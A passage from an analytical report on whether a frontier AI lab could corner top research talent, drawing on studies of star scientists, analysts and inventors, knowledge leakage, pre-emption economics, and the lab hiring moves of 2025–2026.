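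Agrawal and colleagues are cautious about calling the star the cause, because departments that were already improving might have found it easier to hire stars. But they found no rise in output before the star arrived. They also found no similar rise in developmental biology at the same universities, which a general increase in funding would have produced. The star might also have bargained for new posts or brought people along. In that case, the star's arrival would still have helped recruiting, but less because of the star's reputation.

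A department that gains good recruits largely takes them from other departments. That is a drawback for science as a whole, but it appeals to anyone trying to corner the top researchers, because the first star makes the next ones easier to hire. The effect can also reverse when a star leaves, and the same study's estimates imply that the quality of new recruits then fell by about 45 percent.

### How far this applies to frontier labs

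All of these studies count papers and citations, mostly at universities, and none covers AI. Frontier labs differ from universities in ways that make one researcher more valuable in some respects and less in others.

A secretive lab keeps more of the benefit that a star brings to other people than a university does. In the 2008 study, only about 12 percent of the co-authors, or roughly six of the 47, worked at the star's institution. A 5.3 percent fall in the output of those six equals about a third of one scientist's work, so a university that lost a star lost little else. At a secretive lab, nearly all of a researcher's close collaborators work for the same company. If the output of 47 of them fell by 5.3 percent, the lab would lose the equivalent of two and a half people's work.

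University science has been moving the other way. In evolutionary biology, the top fifth of departments produced about 75 percent of citation-weighted papers in 1980 and 60 percent in 2000, according to Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *Collaboration Stars and the Changing Organization of Science* (2013). Over the same period, the top fifth of individual scientists increased their share from 70 to 80 percent. This may be because stars increasingly worked with people at other universities. A frontier lab that forbids outside collaboration keeps its ideas private, but its stars can't work with most of the best people in the field.

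Shared code also spreads ideas faster than papers do. A biologist has to learn a colleague's method and try it in another laboratory. At a frontier lab, an engineer can add a better training method to the shared code, and everyone who uses the next model benefits, including people who have never met the inventor. The German finding that professors did not need good colleagues nearby probably does not apply there. But losing the inventor may matter less, because the lab keeps the code.

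AI researchers probably face the kind of crowding that hurt American mathematicians, but over compute rather than jobs. A growing lab can always create another post, but it can't as easily give every star a share of its largest training runs, and a star who can't test ideas at full scale adds much less. Hundreds of people already depend on a few very expensive runs, which makes a frontier lab more like a particle physics project than a biology department. Both studies of star deaths include a warning that their results may not hold in fields that rely heavily on expensive equipment.

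AI agents could again change how much a top researcher adds. Epoch AI expects the best researchers to become even more valuable as they direct large numbers of agents, since one person's judgement then guides much more work. That seems right as long as people have better judgement than the agents. If agents learn to choose good experiments themselves, a lab could use compute for much of the work it now pays top researchers to do.

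The effect on recruiting seems the most likely to carry over to AI. Researchers in any field want to work with the best people, and when a lab publishes little, its well-known researchers are among the few things outsiders can judge it by. The evidence from biology departments suggests that this helps a weak lab more than a strong one. If so, a challenger should benefit more from hiring its first star than the leader would from hiring its twentieth.

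The leader's advantage in compute counteracts these diminishing returns by making each idea worth more. In the apple-picking example, the first star finds three ideas and the eighth adds only about a quarter of one. If ideas are worth ten times as much to a lab with ten times the compute, the eighth star is worth as much to the leader as about two and a half ideas would be to a challenger. The same person would bring three ideas to a challenger with no stars, so the leader would outbid it only if the leader also cared about keeping those ideas from the challenger.

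## What a researcher takes along and leaves behind

A researcher who changes labs gives up familiar colleagues, code and tools, and may do worse without them. The old lab keeps most of what the researcher has already done there. The apple-picking example leaves out both effects. In it, a star finds three ideas for whichever lab pays the salary, and a lab that loses the star loses the ideas.

### Star analysts who changed banks

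The best evidence on whether performance moves with a person comes from Wall Street. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 investment banks in the United States from 1988 to 1996. Every year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks professional investors to score the analysts who helped them most, and ranks the top four in each industry. The study counted anyone on this list as a star. Fewer than 5 percent of analysts made the list in 1996.

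Analysts' skills should transfer easily between employers. Most analysts live around New York, so they rarely have to move when they change banks, and they still cover the same industry for the same clients. Groysberg and colleagues interviewed people on Wall Street, and 85 percent of them thought an analyst's performance did not depend on the employer.

Yet 46 percent of the analysts did poorly in the year after they changed banks. Performance fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered five years later. The fall was largest for analysts who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. Those who moved between similar banks did worse for two years and then caught up with analysts who had stayed put. Those who moved to a stronger bank had no significant decline. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found a steep decline among analysts who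 moved alone but no significant decline among those who brought colleagues along.

An analyst who had left Merrill Lynch described spending three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab probably has similar trouble, since each lab has its own training code, data and tools for running experiments.

Moving may not have caused all of the decline. People often change jobs at their peak, when they are likely to do worse the next year anyway. That doesn't easily explain why analysts who moved to stronger banks or brought a team held steady, although the stronger banks may have picked people who were still improving. The rankings also depend on investors' votes, so an analyst who moves to a bank with a weaker sales force might lose votes without doing worse research.

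If AI researchers are like the analysts, these results favour the leading lab. A star who joins it from a weaker lab should do about as well as before, while one who leaves it for a weaker lab should do worse. This partly offsets the evidence from biology, where weaker departments gained most from hiring a star. Even a two-year dip does a lot of harm in AI, where a model can be out of date in months. Many stars would not stay long enough to make up for it. About 36 percent of the analysts left their new bank within three years, and another 29 percent in the two years after that.

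Hiring whole teams seems to avoid the dip, but it costs more and can still fail. After the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 people to County NatWest Securities, and most of the stars among them left within two years. Prudential Securities hired 12 star analysts and 30 senior bankers within five months in 1987, ran up losses, and soon fired a quarter of the stars. Groysberg and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their argument, and the October 1987 stock market crash probably added to Prudential's losses.

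Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* calls AI companies' lavish spending on elite talent misguided if they aim to speed up science, because strong institutions outlast any one person. But a lab that wants to beat its rivals has a different aim.

### Do large firms hoard inventors?

A company could even profit from hiring someone who then achieved nothing, if that person would otherwise have worked for a competitor. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) presents a model of how this could happen.

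Suppose an established firm earns 10 from its product. An inventor at a start-up has an idea for a better product that would cost 5 to develop, earn 12 and drive the old one off the market. The start-up would make 7, so it would go ahead. The established firm would not develop the idea itself, because it would spend 5 to earn only 2 more. But it would lose all 10 if the start-up went ahead, so it can offer the inventor more than the start-up's 7 and shelve the idea. With equal bargaining power, the inventor gets 8.5 from the established firm, compared with 3.5 at the start-up if the established firm makes no offer.

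If large firms do this, the inventors they hire should earn more and invent less. Akcigit and Goldschlag tested this by linking the patents of about 760,000 American inventors to government job records. They paired inventors of similar age and patent record. One in each pair had joined a firm more than 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, and the other had joined a firm less than six years old. After the move, inventors at the large, old firms earned 12.6 percent more than their counterparts. They applied for about 6 percent fewer patents, and each application received about 11 percent fewer citations. Large, old firms employed 57 percent of inventors in 2016, up from 49 percent in 2000.

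This fits the charge that big firms hoard talent, but it is weak evidence for it. Akcigit and Goldschlag don't present the estimates as causal, though they do rule out some other explanations. Inventors at large firms were less likely to be managers than those at young firms (23 percent against 31 percent), so moves into management don't explain the patent gap. The gap was also about the same for older and younger inventors.

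However, large firms may just pay everyone more and have inventors make small improvements to existing products. Their new hires' patents did cite the firm's own earlier patents more often. Patenting also fell by about 21 percent among inventors who joined young firms, compared with about 27 percent among those who joined large ones, so most of the drop after a move was not specific to large firms. If a hoarded inventor produces nothing while everyone else works normally, a 6 percent gap means that large firms hoard only about one hire in seventeen. A stronger test would check whether output falls most among people hired away from direct competitors.

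The model also fits frontier labs poorly. It has one start-up with one inventor, so a single hire removes the threat. A frontier lab has several well-funded rivals and would have to buy off all of them. Shelving an idea is profitable only if the old product keeps making money, and rivals' new releases quickly reduce the value of a lab's current AI model. Hoarding researchers would make more sense for a company with an older business to protect, such as web search. Even that company would gradually lose researchers, because only about 40 percent of the inventors hired by large firms were still there in the fifth year.

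### What the old employer loses

The analyst studies measure what the new employer gets. To find out whether the previous location loses anything, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012), in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, tracked citations to the work of 9,483 elite American life scientists. Of these, 2,894 moved to an academic institution at least 50 miles away between 1975 and 2004. They matched papers and patents from before each move with similar ones by scientists who had stayed. Each matched paper came from the same journal and year and had a similar number of citations until the move. Because the work already existed, any later change in citations could not come from the scientist doing better or worse research in the new place.

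The table gives the change in yearly citations per paper or patent, compared with the matches. "Near" means within 25 miles of the scientist's employer.

| Type of citation | Near the old job | Near the new job |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing papers | no clear change (+0.03) | +0.07 |
| Patents citing papers | −0.03 | no clear change (+0.01) |
| Patents citing patents | −0.12 | +0.04 |

After a researcher moved, academics near the old job used the researcher's work as much as before, and those near the new job used it more. Inventors near the old job, most of them at companies, used it less, and Azoulay told MIT News in 2011 that "firms will forget". The fall of 0.12 citations was sizeable, since the average patent had received only about 0.4 from that area in all the years before the move.

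Citations near the new job began to rise two years before the move, which suggests that part of the gain there arises because universities recruit people whose ideas they already use. Old ties also last. Azoulay and colleagues describe an earlier study by Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale of patents that inventors filed after moving. About 50 percent more of the citations to those patents came from the inventor's previous location than if the inventor had never lived there.

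The result for patents may not apply to frontier labs, even though they are companies, because the companies that forgot the scientist's work were only near the scientist and hadn't employed them. A lab that loses a researcher keeps the code, the records of past experiments and the colleagues who worked on them, but loses the researcher's future ideas and anything nobody wrote down. After the move, both labs usually know the method, so hiring people away is a better way to catch up with a rival than to hold one back.

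### Other ways know-how spreads

A lab that never lost a researcher would still lose know-how in other ways:

- Papers and talks. Anyone can use a published method, and researchers sometimes give away more than they intended in a conference presentation.
- Released model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model, and can work out some of the methods behind it.
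- Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Google has long complained about companies that send its models huge numbers of prompts to extract their reasoning, according to Fast Company's account, excerpted in Briefly's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*.
- Shared suppliers. A contractor that produces training data for several labs can learn from one lab's orders what it is working on, and may let it slip to another.
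- Former colleagues and friends. Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mentions often getting "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another.
- Espionage, by hacking or by recruiting insiders.

Rivals also learn from seeing that something works. Once OpenAI showed that a model could solve harder problems by reasoning at length before answering, other labs knew what to aim for.

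*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), identifies 44 ways an adversary could obtain a lab's methods. The 20 experts consulted for the report rated using human sources as highly feasible even for adversaries with few resources. Many of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in a phone call or a chat at a party. The report's example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

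Copying a method still takes resources, so a rival without chips or engineers can do little with a stolen training recipe except perhaps sell it. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

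### What East Germany gained from spying

Espionage is the only route on this list whose economic effect researchers have measured well. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, kept a database of what its informants sent from abroad. It holds 189,725 pieces of information from 1970 to 1989, according to the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*.

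Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, compared the flow of information from spying with the productivity gap between East and West Germany in each industry. They estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. As a hypothetical example, a ratio of 40 percent with the spying would have been about 35 percent without it.

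So two decades of spying by a very capable intelligence service narrowed the gap but came nowhere near closing it. Spying may also have weakened East Germany's own research. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017) notes that the spying crowded out research at home, and that technology the Soviet Union stole often led to dead ends.

Glitz and Meyersson found that most of the gains came from a small number of high-quality pieces of information, so blocking most leaks would not help much if the best secrets still got out. The gains were also larger in industries where East Germany was already close to the West. In AI, the same pattern would mean that leaks help the strongest rivals most, and those are the rivals a country or company has to shut out to corner the field.

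### How long an AI secret lasts

Most of the important AI secrets probably last for months rather than years, though the evidence is thin. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

Shlegeris guesses that the private information available to an employee of a frontier lab is worth about as much as knowing what a well-connected outsider will know 2.5 months from now. Staff at AI companies gave similar answers when Shlegeris asked them. The estimate concerns information useful for making AI safe, so secrets about how to build better models may well last longer.

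OpenAI had an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, by November 2023 and released the model ten months later, in September 2024. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method behind it. By contrast, people at OpenAI and Anthropic had worked out the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, before Google DeepMind published them.

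The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how fast everything spreads together. The AI researcher Shayne Longpre put it at three to six months in the article that Briefly excerpted. Some gaps look shorter. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reported that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that many people on social media called it a cheaper alternative. A week is too short to copy and train a model, so Z.ai must have been developing GLM-5 in parallel.

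Even a secret that never leaks loses value as the field progresses. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, according to a study that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, if a lab had a secret that halved its compute needs, a rival without it would reach the same efficiency about eight months later, though the lab might have found something else by then.

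### Why a closed lab might keep more

The older studies may overstate how easily know-how spreads. The life scientists published their work, so their former neighbours could still read it, but frontier labs publish so little that outsiders often can't read about a method at all. Shlegeris points out that open-weight models probably rely heavily on distillation, so the performance gap between open and closed models may also understate how far behind the open models' developers are in methods.

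Much of the skill in large training runs is also hard to copy. A training system can have tens of thousands of lines of code, and no one person understands all of it. The findings on analysts support this side of the argument, since a star who leaves alone can't take much to a rival if their success depends on the organisation.

There is some statistical evidence of lasting secrets. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how well each model should score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, given its training compute and release date, and checked whether some companies' models consistently did better than predicted. Differences between companies explained 14 to 18 percent of the variation in scores. The two most efficient developers,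 Nvidia and Microsoft, each got about 60 times as much out of their compute as small developers. They conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

Its estimates are least certain for the labs that matter most here. They imply that OpenAI used compute about ten times as efficiently as small developers and Anthropic about nine times, but the margins of error are wide enough to include no advantage at all. Outsiders had to guess how much compute some closed models used. The measure of "secret sauce" also includes the benefit of learning from another model, so a company good at distillation would appear to have secrets of its own. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, and some of the most valuable recent secrets probably concern how to train them.

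Efficiency also varied within companies. Among the major developers, a model near the top of the range used its compute about 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom, after accounting for company and release date. Some of this variation is deliberate, since developers build models for different purposes. But if a lab can't reliably repeat its own best results, a researcher who leaves probably can't repeat them elsewhere either.

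A lab could keep still more to itself by not releasing its best models. Rivals could not distil a model they could not access, and they might not know what it could do. Shlegeris expects withholding models to become more likely if one company pulls well ahead, for instance because its own AI speeds up its research. Competition now pushes labs to release models quickly, and a lab that held one back would lose the revenue.

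A lab's main internal defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people know a whole method. This limits what any one person can take to a rival, but also makes it harder for researchers to build on each other's work. At the highest levels of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, staff work in isolated facilities, go through government-style vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. Many of the best researchers would probably rather work somewhere else. Labs can also use non-compete clauses and trade-secret suits where the law allows them, but a short, simple idea is hard to protect by any of these means. A closed lab has a better chance of protecting complicated engineering that takes a whole team to reproduce.

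## How rivals answer a hiring campaign

A lab that loses researchers to a competitor can pay more to those who remain, hire replacements, or recruit from the competitor in return. AI companies did all of this in 2025 and 2026, so anyone trying to hire all the best researchers would have had to pay them far more than their existing salaries.

### From a raid to a general pay rise

A raid is a job offer to someone who already works elsewhere. Lazear's *Raids and Offermatching* (1984) developed a theory of such moves at a time when most research on job changes dealt with people who spent time out of work between jobs.

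Suppose a researcher earns $5 million a year and is worth $20 million to their current lab and $30 million to a rival. If the two labs bid against each other, the current lab stops at $20 million and the researcher moves for slightly more than that. If the researcher is instead worth $30 million to the current lab and $20 million to the rival, the rival stops at $20 million and the researcher stays. The current lab then pays about $15 million a year more than before, and the rival pays nothing. A rich company can therefore raise its competitors' costs with offers that researchers turn down, as long as it can afford any they accept.

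OpenAI made large counter-offers even before the best-known hiring campaigns began. When some of its staff considered joining SSI, a start-up run by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI reportedly offered them retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity of $20 million or more (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Some of its top researchers could already earn over $10 million a year.

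A company that wins the bidding for a researcher may overpay. Nobody knows exactly what a researcher is worth, and the highest bidder is often the one that has overestimated the most. Economists call this the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) describes an experiment in which people bid for jars of coins worth $8.00. The average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost $2.01 on average.

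The winner's curse is worse when the current employer knows more than the raider. Suppose a researcher could be worth anything from zero to $40 million to their current lab, with every value equally likely, and only that lab knows the figure. The same researcher would be worth 50 percent more to the raider. If the raider bids $30 million, the current lab matches the bid for anyone worth more than that and lets the rest go. The researchers who leave are worth an average of $15 million to the current lab and $22.5 million to the raider, so the raider loses an average of $7.5 million per hire. Any other bid above zero also loses money on average. The raider can break even only if researchers are worth at least twice as much to it as to their current lab, perhaps because it has far more compute.

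The curse is probably weaker for the most famous researchers, because outsiders know more about their work. It is also weaker when people want to leave for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as a disagreement about safety.

Counter-bids also affect people nobody tried to hire. In *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, Caldwell and Harmon used Danish pay records to study how hearing about jobs through former colleagues affects workers. When those colleagues' new employers wanted more staff, the workers' pay tended to rise, even if they stayed where they were.

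Raising other researchers' pay to match could cost a lab more than the counteroffer. Suppose a lab pays 1,000 researchers $1 million a year each, and raises one of them to $30 million to stop a rival from hiring them. That costs an extra $29 million a year. If the others then get 10 percent more, the lab pays about another $100 million a year. The rival has the same problem when its existing staff find out what the newcomers earn.

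### When a leader can afford to keep a rival out

Akcigit and Goldschlag's example of a firm that hires an inventor and shelves the idea builds on an older result, which Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published in 1982. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, explains it with a monopolist and a newcomer who both bid for the patent on a new technology. The newcomer will pay up to the profit it could earn by entering the market. The monopolist will pay up to the profit it would lose if the newcomer entered. So the monopolist wins if

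monopoly profit − monopolist's profit after entry > newcomer's profit.

The monopolist wins if entry would reduce the two firms' combined profit, which it usually would because competition lowers prices. *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2022) shows that a newcomer can still win if its product is different enough and the monopolist would be inefficient at making both.

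Suppose a monopolist earns 10, but it and a newcomer would each earn 4 if they shared the market. The monopolist gains 6 by keeping the newcomer out, and the newcomer gains 4 by getting in. If there is only one patent, or one indispensable researcher, the monopolist can outbid the newcomer by paying just over 4 and keep almost 6 of its 10.

But suppose any one of several researchers would be enough for the newcomer to enter the market. The monopolist then has to keep all of them, and each can ask for the 4 that the newcomer would pay, so keeping n researchers can cost up to 4n.

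| Researchers who could each let the rival in | Most that blocking costs | Left after blocking | Left if the rival enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | −2 | 4 |

With two researchers, the monopolist is already better off letting the rival in. The monopolist might pay less than the maximum if it signs people before the rival makes an offer. But if hundreds of researchers could each help a rival build a competitive model, even small payments to each would total more than 6.

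The exact cut-off depends on how many rivals want to enter. *Auctions of Licences and Market Structure* (Rodriguez, 1997) analyses a monopolist that faces many potential rivals when licences to enter the market are sold one after another. Newcomers bid less for the early licences because they expect later entrants to reduce profits further. In a simple case where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the monopolist would buy two licences to keep rivals out, but not three. If a monopoly earns 10, two firms earn about 4.4 each, three earn 2.5 each and four earn 1.6 each. Buying two licences costs 2.5 + 4.4 and leaves the monopolist 3.1, more than the 2.5 it would earn by letting both rivals in. Buying three costs 8.5 and leaves 1.5, slightly less than the 1.6 it would earn by letting all three in.

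AI already has several frontier labs, which makes blocking newcomers even less attractive. If two firms earn 4.4 each and a third would bring them all down to 2.5, each existing firm would pay at most 1.9 to keep the newcomer out, while the newcomer would pay up to 2.5 to get in. Each existing firm would also rather the other paid. In Rodriguez's model, newcomers then buy every licence. Similarly, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others would all share the benefit of keeping a start-up out of AI, so no lab has much reason to pay the whole cost.

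The original result also depends on assumptions that fit researchers badly: the highest bidder gets the patent, the patent gives perfect protection, and there is no other way into the market. Researchers sometimes turn down the highest bid, their methods leak, and new people enter the field every year. Krishna (1993), in *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations*, found that a monopoly may not last when new capacity is sold in stages. Keeping rivals out at one stage changes the cost of doing so later, so the monopolist may block only the last sale.

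Another assumption is that the buyer keeps what it has bought. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can resell patents, a newcomer that is better at developing the technology always wins the race. A lab can't sell a researcher, but a rival that would make better use of them can try again to hire them next year.

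Research is also uncertain, whereas the 1982 model assumes that the firm that spends the most is sure to succeed. Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* examines what happens when spending only raises the chance of success. In Gilbert's summary of the result, the monopolist spends less than the challenger if the invention would make the old product obsolete, because much of what the monopolist would gain only replaces profits it already has.

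In models of longer races, a company far behind may as well give up if success is certain for whoever first accumulates enough research. But when success is uncertain, the company behind sometimes spends more than the leader, which can rely on what it already knows. In AI, the most aggressive bidder of 2025 was a company trying to catch up.

### Meta's 2025 campaign

In June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a start-up that labels training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence* (Kopytoff, 2025) reports that Meta's AI efforts were lagging behind the competition. Wang and Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, were to run a new superintelligence lab. Within days, Meta had also hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

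OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff packages of $100 million, and boasted that nobody important had accepted. Several researchers left for Meta soon afterwards, but Altman's figure does not show what they were paid, and he had an obvious interest in how the offers looked. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", and promised to keep people by "recalibrating comp" (pay). Meta's offers therefore probably raised pay even for OpenAI researchers who never received one.

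Meta had more trouble with Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up Mira Murati founded after leaving her job as OpenAI's technology chief. Calcalist reported that Meta tried to buy the company and that, after Murati refused, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to recruit more than a dozen of the start-up's engineers. Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?* reported that Meta denied trying to buy it. In the summer of 2025, Murati said no one on her team had accepted an offer from Meta (Business Today, 2025).

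The most famous of these offers went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines who had spent 11 years at Meta, and he turned it down. The Wall Street Journal reported that the package could have reached $1.5 billion over six years, assuming maximum bonuses and a strong share price. That is $250 million a year, about eight times Epoch AI's figure for a star. A Meta spokesperson called the number "inaccurate and ridiculous".

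A few months later, Tulloch joined Meta anyway. Joshi (2025), in *Tulloch to join Meta after refusing its ₹13,000-cr offer*, dates the reports of his move to October 2025 and quotes Thinking Machines as saying he was leaving for "personal reasons". Nobody has disclosed what Meta paid him, so his case is not evidence that a researcher has earned $1.5 billion. It does show that a refusal may last only a few months. In spring 2026, Meta hired five founding members of Thinking Machines, according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta's star AI recruit, is leaving*.

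Tulloch stayed at Meta for about 11 months. He waited until Meta had launched Muse, its new family of models and personal assistant, and then told colleagues he was leaving. Albergotti (2026) was the first to report this, in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was going to Anthropic, though neither company had confirmed it when TNW covered the story. If his shares vested evenly over six years, he would have kept less than a sixth of them, but the actual terms could have been quite different.

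Meta also had to keep its existing staff. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that managers persuaded one engineer to stay until the end of the year by hinting at a new share grant, possibly worth more than $1 million. Meta's share price had risen from about $200 in March 2022 and March 2023 to more than $500, so old grants had become much more valuable than the company intended. Someone granted $400,000 of shares over four years at $200 each would get 500 shares a year, worth $270,000 at $540. That encourages people to stay until the grant ends, but a new one of the same size would pay only $100,000 a year, which gives them a reason to look elsewhere.

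Meta's campaign brought in many people, and by September 2026 the company had released competitive models, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). But the campaign did not leave rivals short of researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing quickly, and even Thinking Machines, a small start-up, resisted Meta's offers for months.

### The moves of 2026

Google seems to have lost more famous researchers in 2026 than any other lab. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and within a day John Jumper left for Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind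 is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

A lab that loses a researcher can sometimes still own part of the researcher's next company. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years to found a start-up called Discovery Loop with three other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. On the same day, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, gave up daily control of the lab to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google may still benefit from Dean's work because its parent company invested in the start-up, as The Week's *Google* (2026) noted.

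Others had left DeepMind to start companies before Dean did. David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first round and reached a valuation of $5.1 billion. Two more DeepMind researchers had founded Reflection AI in 2024.

OpenAI also lost researchers to its rivals. 凤凰网 reported that Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, both co-founders of Thinking Machines, left OpenAI in August 2026, Zoph for Google and Metz for Meta. So within three months, OpenAI hired a leader of Gemini from Google and lost Zoph to Google.

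Anthropic was probably the biggest winner. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by July it had hired co-founders of OpenAI and xAI and the president of Microsoft's AI platform. It also hired people who build data centres, including Google's head of data centre design, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in October in *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic*. These hires may matter as much as some researchers do, because researchers need the compute that data centres provide.

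### What the hiring figures measure

A list of famous names can give a misleading picture of a lab with thousands of staff. Two data companies have tried to measure staff moves more broadly. Zeki Data, a British firm, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, using public information from August 2026. SignalFire, an American venture capital firm, calculated in 2025 how many of each company's hires from the previous two years were still there. Nolan reported both results.

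| Company | Recent hires still there (SignalFire, 2025) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – |

DeepMind's position had clearly worsened since the second quarter of 2023, when Zeki's ratio for it was about 12, but it was still hiring two people for each one it lost. The comparison with other labs is also a little unfair, because it uses DeepMind's figure for the summer of 2026 and the other labs' figures for 2025.

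The ratio of hires to departures depends heavily on how fast a company is growing. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10. One grows by 150 percent, so it hires 160 and has a ratio of 16. The other grows by 20 percent, so it hires 30 and has a ratio of 3, though its researchers are no more likely to leave.

But growth does not seem to explain everything. At its average growth rate, Anthropic would have to hire about 159 people a year for every 100 it started with, and a ratio of 22 implies that it would lose 7. The same calculation for OpenAI gives 118 hires and 21 losses. These numbers are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. Still, the gap in losses is large, and Anthropic also has the higher retention rate.

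The retention rates cover all employees, including many who never worked on a model. According to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), Meta's AI staff do not appear separately on LinkedIn, so Meta's figure probably covers the whole company. That newer edition has no retention rates for individual labs, so the latest ones date from before Meta's campaign. Neither company tracking these moves can detect one until it shows up in public, and both count a star and a recent graduate equally.

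SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1. Differences in company size may explain part of these ratios but are unlikely to explain all of them. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic and everyone were equally likely to switch, three people would leave OpenAI for Anthropic for every one who went the other way.

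Zeki reported that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in language models and systems that also handle images or sound, but it compared percentages rather than numbers of people. In the year to August 2026, these specialists made up 19.2 percent of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6 percent of those who joined. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. It may still have lost better people than it hired, but these figures don't measure ability.

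Even Anthropic's 80 percent retention rate would be poor for someone trying to corner the market. A fifth of the people hired in the previous two years had already left, and a buyer with that record would have to keep replacing them, probably at rising cost.

### What draws people besides pay

Pay only partly explains where researchers went. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues left partly for cash and shares in companies about to go public, but also because of poor morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected to work at a research lab, but Google then asked them to build products. In 2025, DeepMind also reportedly began to delay some papers by six months and made others harder to publish, which keeps ideas inside the company but can drive out researchers who want to publish them.

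Compute is less of an advantage in competing for researchers than it might seem. DeepMind has Google's resources but still loses people to OpenAI and Anthropic, which can also offer a great deal of compute. Silver and Dean left for start-ups that almost certainly have less compute than Google.

Colleagues are a stronger draw, as the evidence from biology departments suggests. Adler and Pritzel went to the same lab as Jumper. Murati hired 20 people from OpenAI before announcing Thinking Machines. The pull of colleagues helps a lab that has just made a famous hire, but also anyone who leaves to start a new one. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that a much larger number of DeepMind researchers than usual were setting up their own companies and "bringing some of their friends with them".

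Anthropic has also attracted people who care about AI safety. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, moved there in 2024 and accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. But a lab that recruits people for their principles may lose them if it stops living up to those principles. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to leave in September 2026 because he feared that the labs were racing to build something nobody could control.

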